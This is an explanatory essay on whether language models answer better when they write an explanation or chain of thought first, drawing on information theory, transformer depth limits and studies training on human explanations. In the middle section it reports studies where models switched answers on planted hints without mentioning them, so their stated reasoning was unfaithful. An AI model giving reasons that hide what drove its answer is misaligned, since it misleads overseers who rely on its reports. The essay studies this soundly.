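# Does explaining first help a language model predict?

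## What would it mean for an explanation to help a prediction?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question and, if the user asks, give reasons for the answer. Researchers call these reasons a self-explanation, and the model can write them before or after the answer. Reasons written first, as a series of steps, are usually called a chain of thought. Since 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. They do this mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want.

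Many people assume that a model answers better if it writes its reasons first. One reason, given in the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), is that explanations add context, which can raise accuracy. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) calls it natural to think of the explanation first and then decide, but argues for the opposite order.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) found in *e-SNLI* that accuracy fell slightly when they trained networks to explain before labelling. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, took this as "casting doubt on the inherent usefulness of the explanation to the prediction". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, still warn that merely asking a model to explain can change its decision or make it less accurate. How far the doubt is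 justified depends a good deal on what "help" means.

### Before the answer and after it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in the prompt plus whatever the model has already written, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An explanation can therefore change the answer only if the model writes it before the answer.

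Two examples show how different such text can be. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes the first, which comes from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. In an invented country, 30% of people own at least one TV, and 24% of those people own at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all people who own at least four. In its chain of thought, the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 0.072 and picks 7.2%. That product appears in the question only as one of the five answer options.

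The other is a one-line film review: "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education." Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain such reviews by scoring every word, then label them positive or negative. It gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each, "rare" 0.5, and "of" 0, then labeled the review positive. The explanation only comments on words already in the review.

Write x for the question, z for the explanation and y for the answer, and read p(y|x) as the probability of y given x. The possible orders, in notation close to that of Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, are these:

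- Direct answering: the model draws y from p(y|x), with no text in between.
- Explain-then-predict: the model draws z from p(z|x) and then y from p(y|x,z). Chain of thought has this form.
- Predict-then-explain: the model draws y from p(y|x) and then z from p(z|x,y).
- Pipeline: one model draws z from p(z|x), and a second model, which never sees the question, draws y from its own distribution q(y|z).

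In predict-then-explain, the explanation z cannot affect the answer y, because the answer comes first. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tie this to their use of greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most likely next token and never revises. If a program instead drafted several complete outputs and kept the one with the best score, it could select a poor answer because the explanation after it was fluent.

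A reasoning model may write pages of chain of thought before it prints an answer followed by a justification. The justification can't have affected the answer, but the chain of thought could have. Getting a direct answer from such a model means suppressing the chain of thought, not just asking for a short reply.

The pipeline is attractive because it has to derive its answer from the explanation. Camburu and colleagues built two for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their pipelines labelled 81.59% and 81.71% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 83.96% for a network that read the pair, labelled it and then explained the label.

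It also has a weakness called label leakage. The wording of an explanation can reveal the answer, so the second model need not use the reasons. "A woman is a person" can reasonably explain both why "a woman is in the park" implies "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park". But an annotator who writes "there cannot be no person in the park" has revealed the label. A classifier that saw only human-written explanations identified the right label 96.83% of the time.

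(The names vary between papers, which causes real confusion. Camburu and colleagues call their pipeline "explain-then-predict". Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, also keep that name for predictors that see only the explanation, and file chain of thought under "predict-and-explain". Ye and Durrett, like Huang and colleagues, use "explain-then-predict" for a model that still has the question in front of it, which is how people normally use language models.)

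### Total effect and content effect

The simplest measure of help is the total effect, which is the model's accuracy when it writes an explanation first minus its accuracy when it answers directly. Users can decide from the total effect whether to ask for an explanation, but they can't tell what caused any improvement, because an explanation also gives the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it must answer.

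The content effect deals with this by changing the comparison. It is accuracy with the model's own explanation minus accuracy with uninformative text of the same length in its place, a row of dots for example. Let A(z) be accuracy with the model's explanation, A(f) accuracy with the filler and A(0) accuracy with nothing before the answer. Then

total effect = A(z) − A(0)

content effect = A(z) − A(f)

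total effect = content effect + [A(f) − A(0)]

The bracketed term is the effect of the added length alone. It can be negative, because a row of dots is unusual input for a model. In an invented example, a model scores 70% when it answers directly, 64% after dots and 70% after its own explanation. The total effect is zero and the content effect is six points. The explanation's content only makes up for the six points lost with the dots, so a user would gain nothing by asking for an explanation.

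Even the total effect of explaining is hard to separate from the effect of the prompt, because making a model explain itself requires changing the prompt. Huang and colleagues treat the same model under two prompts as two different models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that just adding "Please answer this question" can lower accuracy.

The film reviews illustrate why this matters. ChatGPT labelled 92% of them correctly when it answered directly and 85% when it scored the words first, a total effect of minus seven points. When it scored the words after giving the label, so that the scores could not influence the label, it got 88% right. These results suggest that four of those seven points were lost because of the request to explain, and only three because of reading the explanation. But there were only 100 reviews, so the three-point difference is three reviews and could easily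 be due to chance.

Ye and Durrett found the same pattern with the sign reversed. They tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, on small synthetic puzzles (who hangs out with a student, given a list of who knows whom and who does what). It was right 72.0% of the time without explanations, 81.1% with the explanation after the answer and 86.9% with the explanation before it. Their prompts contained 16 worked examples, and explanations in those examples can influence the answer even when the model writes its own explanation afterward. Of the 14.9-point gain, 9.1 points appeared even when the model answered before explaining.

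Both experiments used outdated models, so we can infer little about current ones from either result. But the design problem still applies: an experimenter who compares explain-then-predict only with direct answering will attribute any effect of the new prompt to the explanation.

### Four questions under one word

Someone who asks whether explanations "help" or "work" may be asking any of the following.

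1. Does writing z raise accuracy?
2. Does y depend on what z says?
3. Is z faithful, that is, does it truly describe what produced y?
4. Does z help an observer foresee what the model will do?

Accuracy can be measured by counting right answers under two conditions, but testing whether y depends on z requires changing z and seeing whether y changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with the TV sum by changing 24% to 20% in the middle of the chain of thought and letting the model continue. The model arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. It followed the altered text even though the original question, with the original 24%, was still in its context.

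An explanation is decorative if removing or replacing it wouldn't change the answer. The word scores for the film review may well be decorative, since a model would probably not call that sentence negative even without them, but only removing or changing them would settle it. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to single steps. They slightly change the numbers in one step and measure how much the model's probability for its original final answer shifts. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is needed, and once with the earlier steps also altered, to test whether the step can support the answer without them. A step counts as decorative if the probability barely shifts in either case. By this measure, about 35% of the steps that the reasoning model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH, a set of competition problems, were decorative.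 This doesn't mean that a third of its explanations were decorative, because a chain of thought with many decorative steps can still contain the one that determines the answer.

If every explanation were decorative in this sense, the content effect would be zero. But a zero effect doesn't show that every explanation is decorative, because explanations can correct some answers and introduce errors in an equal number of others.

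An explanation z is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the label. Suppose a model labels the film review positive because sentences that begin "Offers that rare" nearly always appear in praise, and then gives "entertainment" and "education" as its reasons. The label is right and the reasons are sensible, but those reasons didn't produce the label. Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and from utility, which is whether it helps them do something.

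*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help observers, in this case other models, predict a model's behaviour. An explanation could do this even if it came after the answer and contributed nothing to it.

Accuracy, dependence and faithfulness can vary separately in practice. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short at each sentence and asked a 175-billion-parameter assistant to answer from what was left. On LogiQA, logic questions from China's civil service examination, the full chain of thought raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. Yet the answers given after a cut, averaged over the cut points, differed from the final answer about a quarter of the time. On the easy half of ARC, which contains school science questions, accuracy stayed at 96% and cutting the text changed about 2% of answers. The total effect on accuracy was almost the same for both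 tasks, but answers depended on the text roughly ten times as much on LogiQA, where the gains and losses must have nearly cancelled. In Ye and Durrett's puzzles, accuracy rose by nine points even though the explanation came after the answer, which therefore could not depend on it.

A model's answer can also depend on an unfaithful explanation, or not depend on a faithful one. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted hints in their prompts, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option X, with X chosen at random. They kept the cases where the model switched to X, and tracked its confidence in that answer after each step of its chain of thought. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, confidence in X often rose over the chain of thought, although the model never mentioned the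 hint. In those cases the explanation influenced the answer but was unfaithful. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, confidence in X was high from the start and stayed roughly flat, even where the model wrote that it was relying on the hint. There the explanation was faithful, at least about the hint, but seems to have done little to produce the answer. Its faithfulness didn't improve accuracy either, because the hint was random.

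A chain of thought that leaves the answer unchanged is not necessarily unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful text more often on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, and unchanged answers mostly where it was strong.

### Two forms of the doubt

The strong form of the doubt is that writing an explanation z first either leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it, whatever the task, and that any apparent gain comes from the prompt.

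One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that writing an explanation adds nothing to accuracy, and AQuA looks like one. Lanham and colleagues found that chain of thought raised accuracy on these algebra problems from 28% to 43% and changed the answer more than 60% of the time. A defender can reply that this is a total effect, and that the gain might have come from the extra computation rather than from what the words say. That reply is coherent, but it defends only a claim about the content effect and concedes that writing the explanation can improve accuracy. The original claim is easier to defend for tasks like labelling the film review, where a model that knows the words has little left to work out.

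According to the weak form, explanations add little outside certain tasks, and where they do help, it is seldom because of the reasons they give. The whole gain on AQuA is compatible with this view, and so is even a large content effect there, because a chain of thought contains more than reasons. In the TV sum, the useful part may be just 0.072, an intermediate result that the model wrote down and could then read back. The sentence around it, about which people own what, might not help. A film review has no such number to write down, and an explanation of its label consists almost entirely of reasons.

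The weak form therefore makes two separate claims. The first is about where the total effect is large, and it would be false if explaining first brought solid gains on tasks of judgement and interpretation. The second is about which parts of the text produce the effect, and it would be false if changing the stated reasons while keeping every intermediate result the same regularly changed the answer.

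## How could text the model wrote itself improve its answer?

The best argument for the doubt needs only a few lines of probability. Let X be the question, Z the explanation and Y the correct answer (so capital Y is not the model's own answer, which was y above). By the time anyone asks the question, training is over and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. The model therefore makes Z out of X and U, where U stands for the random numbers that the program uses to pick tokens. U has nothing to do with the correct answer, so once X is given, Z doesn't depend on Y:

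p(z|x,y) = p(z|x)

Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|x,z) = p(y|x) · p(z|x,y) / p(z|x) = p(y|x)

and so

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z) = 0

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and I(Y;Z|X) is the information that Z adds about Y for someone who already knows X. An ideal predictor computes p(y|x) exactly and always chooses the most probable answer, so its own explanation would not change its choice.

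This is one form of the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) covers a version for single strings, in which a randomised program can add information only with negligible probability. *ResidualAuth* (2026), which is about the permissions AI agents must track, extends the proof to chains of thought, rounds of reflection and any number of repeated samples, so writing more doesn't help either. If an agent's memory has dropped a permission, further reasoning won't recover it. The limit applies to every real model too, unless new information enters the text from outside, such as a search result.

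But applied to accuracy, this argument leads to false conclusions. The question about TVs already determines its answer, because 24% of 30% is 7.2%. H(Y|X) is therefore zero before the model writes anything, and an ideal predictor has nothing to work out. Yet the model that Lanham and colleagues tested got most such problems wrong when it answered directly. By the same reasoning, a mathematician learns nothing from proving a theorem, since the axioms already imply it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, count this among the apparent paradoxes of information theory and attribute it to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

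### Information within reach

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. One of their examples is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the classical sense, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Anyone else learns next to nothing until somebody does the decrypting. To measure the difference, Xu and colleagues fix a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use, and define

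H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that predictors f in V can reach

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to y after reading x, and ∅ means no input. The second quantity is the usable information in X about Y. If V contains every possible function, it equals the classical quantity. If V is smaller, processing X can raise it, so a decrypted message can contain more usable information than the encrypted one.

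The difference H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z) measures how much an explanation Z helps the model predict Y from X. It can be well above zero even though its classical counterpart is exactly zero. Xu and colleagues describe such a gain as information that computation creates. *Data Checklist* (2024) says, more cautiously, that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

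The definition can overstate how much explanations help. V must include predictors that ignore their input, and H_V is the score of the best predictor in the set, so extra text can't hurt by definition. But a trained model is just one predictor, and it may be unable to ignore a bad explanation, as happened with the altered TV sum.

Whoever decrypts the messages has something the reader lacks, such as a key or a much bigger computer. A language model writes Z with the same network that then reads it. Writing Z down can still help because the model runs the network once for every token of Z, while a direct answer has to come out of a single run.

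### One pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer updates the numbers at every position in the text, using what the layer below computed at that position and earlier ones. A result from layer 10 is therefore available to layer 11 but not to layer 9. One pass through a model with L layers allows at most L steps that build on one another. A longer prompt, or a row of dots, lets each layer do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add steps.

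*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts more finely, in basic operations such as adding two numbers. In one pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the longest sequence of operations that each depend on the one before is at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text raises this limit by only 20 operations. But a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass and starts the count again.

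A small invented example shows what this means. A prompt contains the following table, which the model has never met before:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The task is to start at 3 and apply the table eight times. The route is 3 → 0 → 7 → 5 → 2 → 9 → 6 → 1 → 4, so the answer is 4.

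Suppose the model has four layers and each layer can do one lookup. When it answers directly, the first layer gets to 0, the second to 7, the third to 5 and the fourth to 2. The pass ends there, four lookups short, and the model has to guess. If it writes out each step instead, it looks up 3 in the first pass and writes 0. In the next pass it reads the 0 and writes 7. After eight passes of one lookup each, the text is "0 7 5 2 9 6 1 4", and the last digit is the answer.

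H(Y|X) is zero because the prompt determines the answer. For predictors as limited as this one, H_V(Y|X) is about log₂10, or 3.3 bits, while H_V(Y|X,Z) is zero. But writing can also introduce errors, because each lookup can go wrong and the next pass will build on the wrong digit. If a single lookup is right 99% of the time, all eight are right only about 92% of the time.

A single pass could also do more than the example suggests. A wide enough layer could look up all ten digits at once and build a new table that covers two steps (3 goes to 7, 7 goes to 2 and so on). The next layer could combine that table with itself to cover four steps, and the third layer could cover eight. A four-layer model that had learned this method would need only three of its layers to reach the answer, so writing out the digits would not help. The same method takes only ten rounds to do 1,024 lookups. The number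 of layers still limits how many lookups the model can do in a single pass, but that limit is much higher than one per layer.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured that limit on a harder version of the task, in which each step can apply a different table. Formally, the model multiplies a sequence of elements from A₅, a group of 60 permutations. Small transformers trained without a chain of thought kept the running product correct for about 8 elements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. This is far more than one step per layer, as expected if the networks had found shortcuts. Models that wrote the running product after every element solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128.

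### What theorists have proved

Experiments like this can't show that a cleverer network would fail too. To settle that, theorists ask how the number of written steps has to grow with n, the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give these answers:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class for circuits of fixed depth whose gates can count |
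| About log n | Only problems in L, the class for programs whose memory grows as log n |
| About n | Among others, every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, the class for programs that run in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The lookup task with changing tables is an example, with the ten digits as states. If a standard conjecture holds (that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹), there are finite-state machines that no transformer can simulate on long enough inputs without writing steps.

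The results depend on assumptions about the network. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of its internal numbers grow with the logarithm of the text length. To show what linear and polynomial numbers of steps make possible, they also use an idealised form of attention, in which each position attends equally to some positions and ignores the rest. They also need a mask that hides the current token and a slight generalisation of the usual normalisation. They could not identify any concrete reasoning problem where a short chain, with a logarithmic number of steps, would help.

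*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes fixed precision instead, which is closer to real hardware. With no written steps, or even about log n of them for an input of length n, such a transformer stays within AC⁰, a class of fixed-depth circuits that can't compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With T steps, for any T polynomial in n, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

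The proof resembles the lookup example. Each written token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the text, the rest of the layer computes the output, and the model writes it down for later gates to use. But Li and colleagues put the circuit's wiring into the numbers that mark each token's position, and they allow a different network for every input length. The method for solving the problem is therefore built into the construction. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

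Li and colleagues also trained small transformers. Training on worked steps gives a model more feedback per problem, which might account for its advantage, so they gave other models the same intermediate results as training targets without letting them write the results out and read them back. On the serial tasks, the models that could write did better, by a wide margin when the network had few layers. On composing permutations of five objects, the accuracy of models that couldn't write mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing. On addition with remainders, which a network can do in parallel, shallow models did well without writing as long as the sequences were not too long.

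Large models seem to struggle long before they reach any of these limits. He et al. tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on their A₅ task, describing it as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% at any length of four or more rotations, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The Qwen3 models had to read the effect of each rotation from the prompt, which is harder than using a table learned in training. Still, a two-layer network can track about eight elements, so a model this size probably has enough layers for four rotations. It more likely failed because it had never learned to combine them in one pass.

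### Facts that the model learned separately

What a model learns to do in one pass depends partly on which facts appeared together in its training data. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's country pages name the capital and its city pages describe the climate, but a country page seldom gives its capital's climate. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris then only has to give the climate of Paris, so it answers two familiar questions instead of one unfamiliar one.

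They prove a simple version of this for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The model trains only on neighbouring pairs, under an objective that also pulls its estimates a little towards treating all values as equally likely. Let p be the true probability of some value of a distant variable, given the first one, and let k be the number of possible values. The estimates are then

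direct: 1/k

through the variables in between: λ · p + (1 − λ)/k, with λ between 0 and 1

The direct estimate is flat because nothing in the training data links the two variables. The stepwise estimate keeps part of the true relationship, so it is more accurate when the variables are related.

Prystawski and colleagues then tested the idea with ten-layer transformers. They built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. In the main condition, each training sample showed only a small neighbourhood of related variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models had to predict one member of such a pair from the other. They came much closer to the true probabilities when they first wrote values for the variables in between, and they did about as well when they chose those variables themselves. Writing values for irrelevant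 variables didn't help, and writing steps made no substantial difference when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once. For related pairs that appeared together in the local samples, the models' direct answers were already almost perfect.

Prystawski and colleagues used small networks in artificial worlds, and they averaged each stepwise estimate over ten sampled texts. The errors were large when they averaged only a few, because each text fixes particular values along the way. A single explanation could therefore give a poor estimate.

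In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) apply a similar idea to the steps of a derivation. If the most recent tokens contain everything needed for the next step, a model only has to learn short transitions, which it can combine into derivations that were not in its training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some training solutions included the resulting equation with each operation ("subtract 10 from both sides"), while others listed only the operations.

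Accuracy was higher when the current equation, which records the model's progress, appeared more often. Models that learned only from the operations, which describe what the model is doing, did no better than a model that answered immediately. This bears on the suspicion that only the 0.072 was useful in the TV sum. Models that wrote the equation often were also more fragile, because they tended to carry the error forward if they wrote a wrong one.

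### Where explaining first should help

If this account is right, the total effect should be large when an answer takes more dependent steps than the model has learned to do in one pass. It should grow with the number of steps, provided the text gets longer too. A two-sentence explanation shouldn't be enough for a fifty-step calculation. The effect should also be large for questions that combine facts that rarely appear together, even if there are only two.

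For judgements that take one step, it should be small. Labelling the film review mostly means weighing its words against each other, and a layer can do that for all the words at once. TC⁰ circuits even have a gate for something similar, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. (If explaining first did bring large gains on such tasks, the cause would have to be something else, such as help in recalling facts.)

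How hard a question seems to people is a poor guide to whether a model needs to write out intermediate results to answer it. It may be difficult to decide whether a joke is cruel, yet the decision needs no intermediate result. Deciding whether a rule applies also looks like a judgement, but if the rule has four exceptions and one of them has its own exception, the answer depends on a series of smaller answers. Models also differ in which questions require written steps, since a model that has learned a shortcut no longer needs them.

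Even where writing is necessary, the theorems don't require the text to be an explanation in the ordinary sense. In the lookup task, the digits "0 7 5 2 9 6 1 4" are the only text the model needs, and they give no reasons. In Li and colleagues' construction, the text is a string of zeros and ones. He and colleagues state that the chain need not be faithful or readable for their theorems to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do expect chains of thought to be fairly readable at present, because developers train models mostly to imitate human writing. They warn that much more reinforcement learning, which rewards text for being useful in solving problems, could make the text harder to read.

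## Did models trained on human explanations predict better?

Before language models could explain their answers on request, researchers trained them to do so using human-written examples. They paid people to write explanations for thousands of questions, trained a model on the questions, answers and explanations, and tested whether it answered new questions better. Most of these experiments used models from before 2025 that were small for their time, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But an advantage of this method over prompting is that the experimenter decides who writes the explanations and which ones the model sees in training and at test time.

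### The e-SNLI experiment

Camburu and colleagues started from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. They hired 6,325 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to explain the labels. Each worker saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation using them. For the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the worker explained the contradiction by saying that holding a stick means using one's hands. The researchers graded 1,000 explanations and found errors in just under 10%.

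There was reason to hope that explanations would stop networks from taking shortcuts. SNLI contains accidental clues to the right label. For example, "sleeping" and "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions. Explanations seem much harder than labels to produce from such clues. Although the task is to compare two sentences, a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66% of the labels right. When a similar network had to write the explanation from the second sentence alone, it got only about 7% right.

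Camburu and colleagues then trained networks of two designs. In predict-then-explain, an encoder turns the two sentences into a list of numbers. A classifier picks the label from those numbers, and a decoder writes an explanation from those numbers and the label. Learning to write explanations also trains the encoder the classifier relies on, but it didn't make the classifier more accurate. Accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same classifier trained only on labels, and the difference was well within the variation between runs.

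The second design, the pipeline, lost a little over two points of accuracy but produced better explanations. The researchers graded about 64% of the better pipeline's explanations as correct, compared with 35% for predict-then-explain.

The pipeline's labelling network was right almost 97% of the time when people wrote the explanations. Accuracy was about 15 points lower when a network wrote them, so the loss came from the generated explanations rather than the labelling.

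### What a human explanation gives away

The workers saw the correct label before writing their explanations, so their explanations, unlike a model's own, could add information about the answer. They might include a fact about the world that the question leaves out, or just the label.

An explanation can reveal the label even when it is garbled, as one of the pipeline's explanations shows. In the first sentence, three firefighters come out of a subway station, and in the second, they put out a fire inside it. The network generated an explanation saying that firemen "putting out of a subway station" does not imply that they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues gave this explanation zero for correctness, but the pipeline's label, neutral, was right. Workers often used the phrase "does not imply" for neutral pairs, so a classifier can learn to rely on that phrase and ignore the rest.

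To find out how common this is, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted 1,221 explanations from CoS-E by hand. CoS-E adds human explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They found the following:

| Kind of explanation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives away the answer, adds no knowledge | 44.8% | A cheap book is found in a discount store: "discount shop retail shop" |
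| Does neither | 43.7% | People like a large house for its space: "This word is most relevant" |
| Gives away the answer and adds knowledge | 6.7% | The Spanish-speaking country with great coffee is Mexico: Mexico produces a lot of coffee |
| Adds knowledge only | 4.8% | A basketball with a hole in it isn't full of air: air can't stay in an object with a hole |

They also trained T5-base, a Google language model with about 220 million parameters, on questions of which 5% came with a human explanation. At test time, the model read a human explanation for every question. It got 89% right where the explanation only gave away the answer, and 55% where the explanation did neither.

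On the 59 questions whose explanations added knowledge without leaking the answer, accuracy was 60%, which Sun and colleagues report as a 47% relative improvement over a baseline of 41%. That baseline is too low because it comes from a model that was given explanations without having trained on any, and the unfamiliar text reduced its accuracy on the full set from 57% to 46%. A fairer baseline would be the same model's accuracy on those 59 questions without explanations.

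Sun and colleagues have better evidence from QuaRTz, a set of questions about how quantities relate, such as whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks. Each question comes with a general statement that doesn't name the answer, here that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume. T5-base got 70.9% right without the statements and 81.5% when it had them for every question, in training and at test time. When only 5% of the training questions had statements, it did slightly worse than without any. Human reasons can therefore help without leaking the answer, if enough of the training questions include them.

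The order of sentences in an explanation can reveal the answer even if no single sentence does. In ECQA, a more careful set of explanations for the same CommonsenseQA questions, the workers always discussed the correct option before the wrong ones. A T5-base model trained on a small share of these explanations reached 93.9% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 76.7% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the test explanations, so the model had partly learned to rely on which option came first.

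### Counting only what is new

These results make it risky to judge an explanation by how well a second model can predict the answer from it. In *REV* (2022), Chen, Brahman and colleagues address this by comparing each explanation with a vacuous one, which only combines the question and answer into a statement. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is the refrigerator, the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator," which states the answer without giving a reason for it.

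Let b be the vacuous explanation, r the real one and y the answer. Chen and colleagues train two models on human explanations. Model g′ reads only b, while model g reads both r and b. The score is

REV = log g[r,b](y) − log g′[b](y)

where the brackets hold what each model reads and the result is the probability that it gives to y. This is a version of the usable information that Xu and colleagues defined, with the vacuous explanation as the starting point. In an invented example, g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5 after reading the vacuous sentence, and g gives it 0.8 after also reading that cold slows decay. The score is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. An explanation that only repeats the answer should score about zero, and one that points to a different answer should score below zero.

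On ECQA, REV correctly gave vacuous explanations low scores. Two earlier metrics gave them high scores because they measure how much an explanation improves a model's predictions compared with no explanation. One of the two did so despite adjusting for leakage.

A REV score can never exceed −log g′[b](y), so if g′ could always pick out the answer from the vacuous sentence, no explanation could score above zero. A wrong answer can also get a positive score if its explanation supports it with something new. REV therefore measures what an explanation adds to the case for an answer, not whether writing the explanation made the answer more accurate.

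### When a model has to write the explanation

New questions don't come with human explanations, so the model has to generate its own. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* compares explain-then-predict with predict-then-explain, using T5-base throughout. Its explain-then-predict model, unlike the e-SNLI pipeline, can use the question as well as the explanation when it picks a label. In predict-then-explain, the labelling step uses no explanations, even in training, so it is as accurate as answering directly.

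In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write the explanations. BERT, a Google model for classifying text, read the question and the explanation and gave the answer. Sun and colleagues also tested T5-base with explanations that another T5-base had generated. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each experiment. In both of the last two columns, the answering model read generated explanations at test time, but it had trained on different data.

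| Experiment | No explanation | Human explanation | Generated, trained on human ones | Generated, trained on generated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, e-SNLI | 90.8 | – | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, CoS-E | 57.7 | – | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| Kunz and colleagues, e-SNLI | 89.8 | 99.3 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| Kunz and colleagues, ECQA | 33.8 | 94.5 | 25.3 | 46.0 |
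| Sun and colleagues, CoS-E | 57.0 | 78.5 | – | 43.9 |
| Sun and colleagues, ECQA | 57.0 | 96.6 | – | 44.6 |

Models trained on human explanations learned to rely on them, and predicted less accurately when another model wrote the explanations. On ECQA, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.5% with human explanations to 25.3% with model-written ones, where guessing would give 20%. It would have done better with no explanation. Its training included no poor explanations, so it could not learn when to ignore them.

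Training on generated explanations, the obvious remedy, has had mixed results. It recovered most of the loss in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, and it matched direct answering on an older version of CoS-E with three options per question. But Sun and colleagues' models stayed about 13 points below direct answering. This may be because their generator wrote the training explanations for questions it had already trained on, so those explanations may have been better than the ones it wrote for new questions. In support of this, models trained on the generated explanations did nearly as well when given human explanations as models trained on human ones. But the other experiments probably had the same problem, so it can't be the only reason.

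Only Kunz and colleagues found a clear gain, of about 12 points on ECQA. They first trained BERT on human explanations and then trained it further on generated ones. But BERT started at just 33.8%, and even with explanations it stayed well below T5-base's score on CommonsenseQA questions without explanations. The method also drew on GPT-2's knowledge, so some of the gain may come from having a second model rather than from explaining.

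Kunz and colleagues also checked whether better explanations led to better answers. They compared two versions of GPT-2, one trained only to write explanations and one also trained to pick the answer. On ECQA, human raters found a valid line of reasoning in 28.5% of the first model's explanations and 10.7% of the second's. BERT's accuracy was 46.0% with the first model's explanations and 46.8% with the second's.

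One question is how an archaeologist felt when he saw artifacts he knew were fake, and one wrong option is "painful memories". The first model sensibly wrote that painful memories are not a feeling. The second wrote that a person who is afraid of being embarrassed is called a bad person. Kunz and colleagues suggest that such nonsense may help because it brings in relevant words like "embarrassed", but they did not test this.

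### Explanations as a training signal

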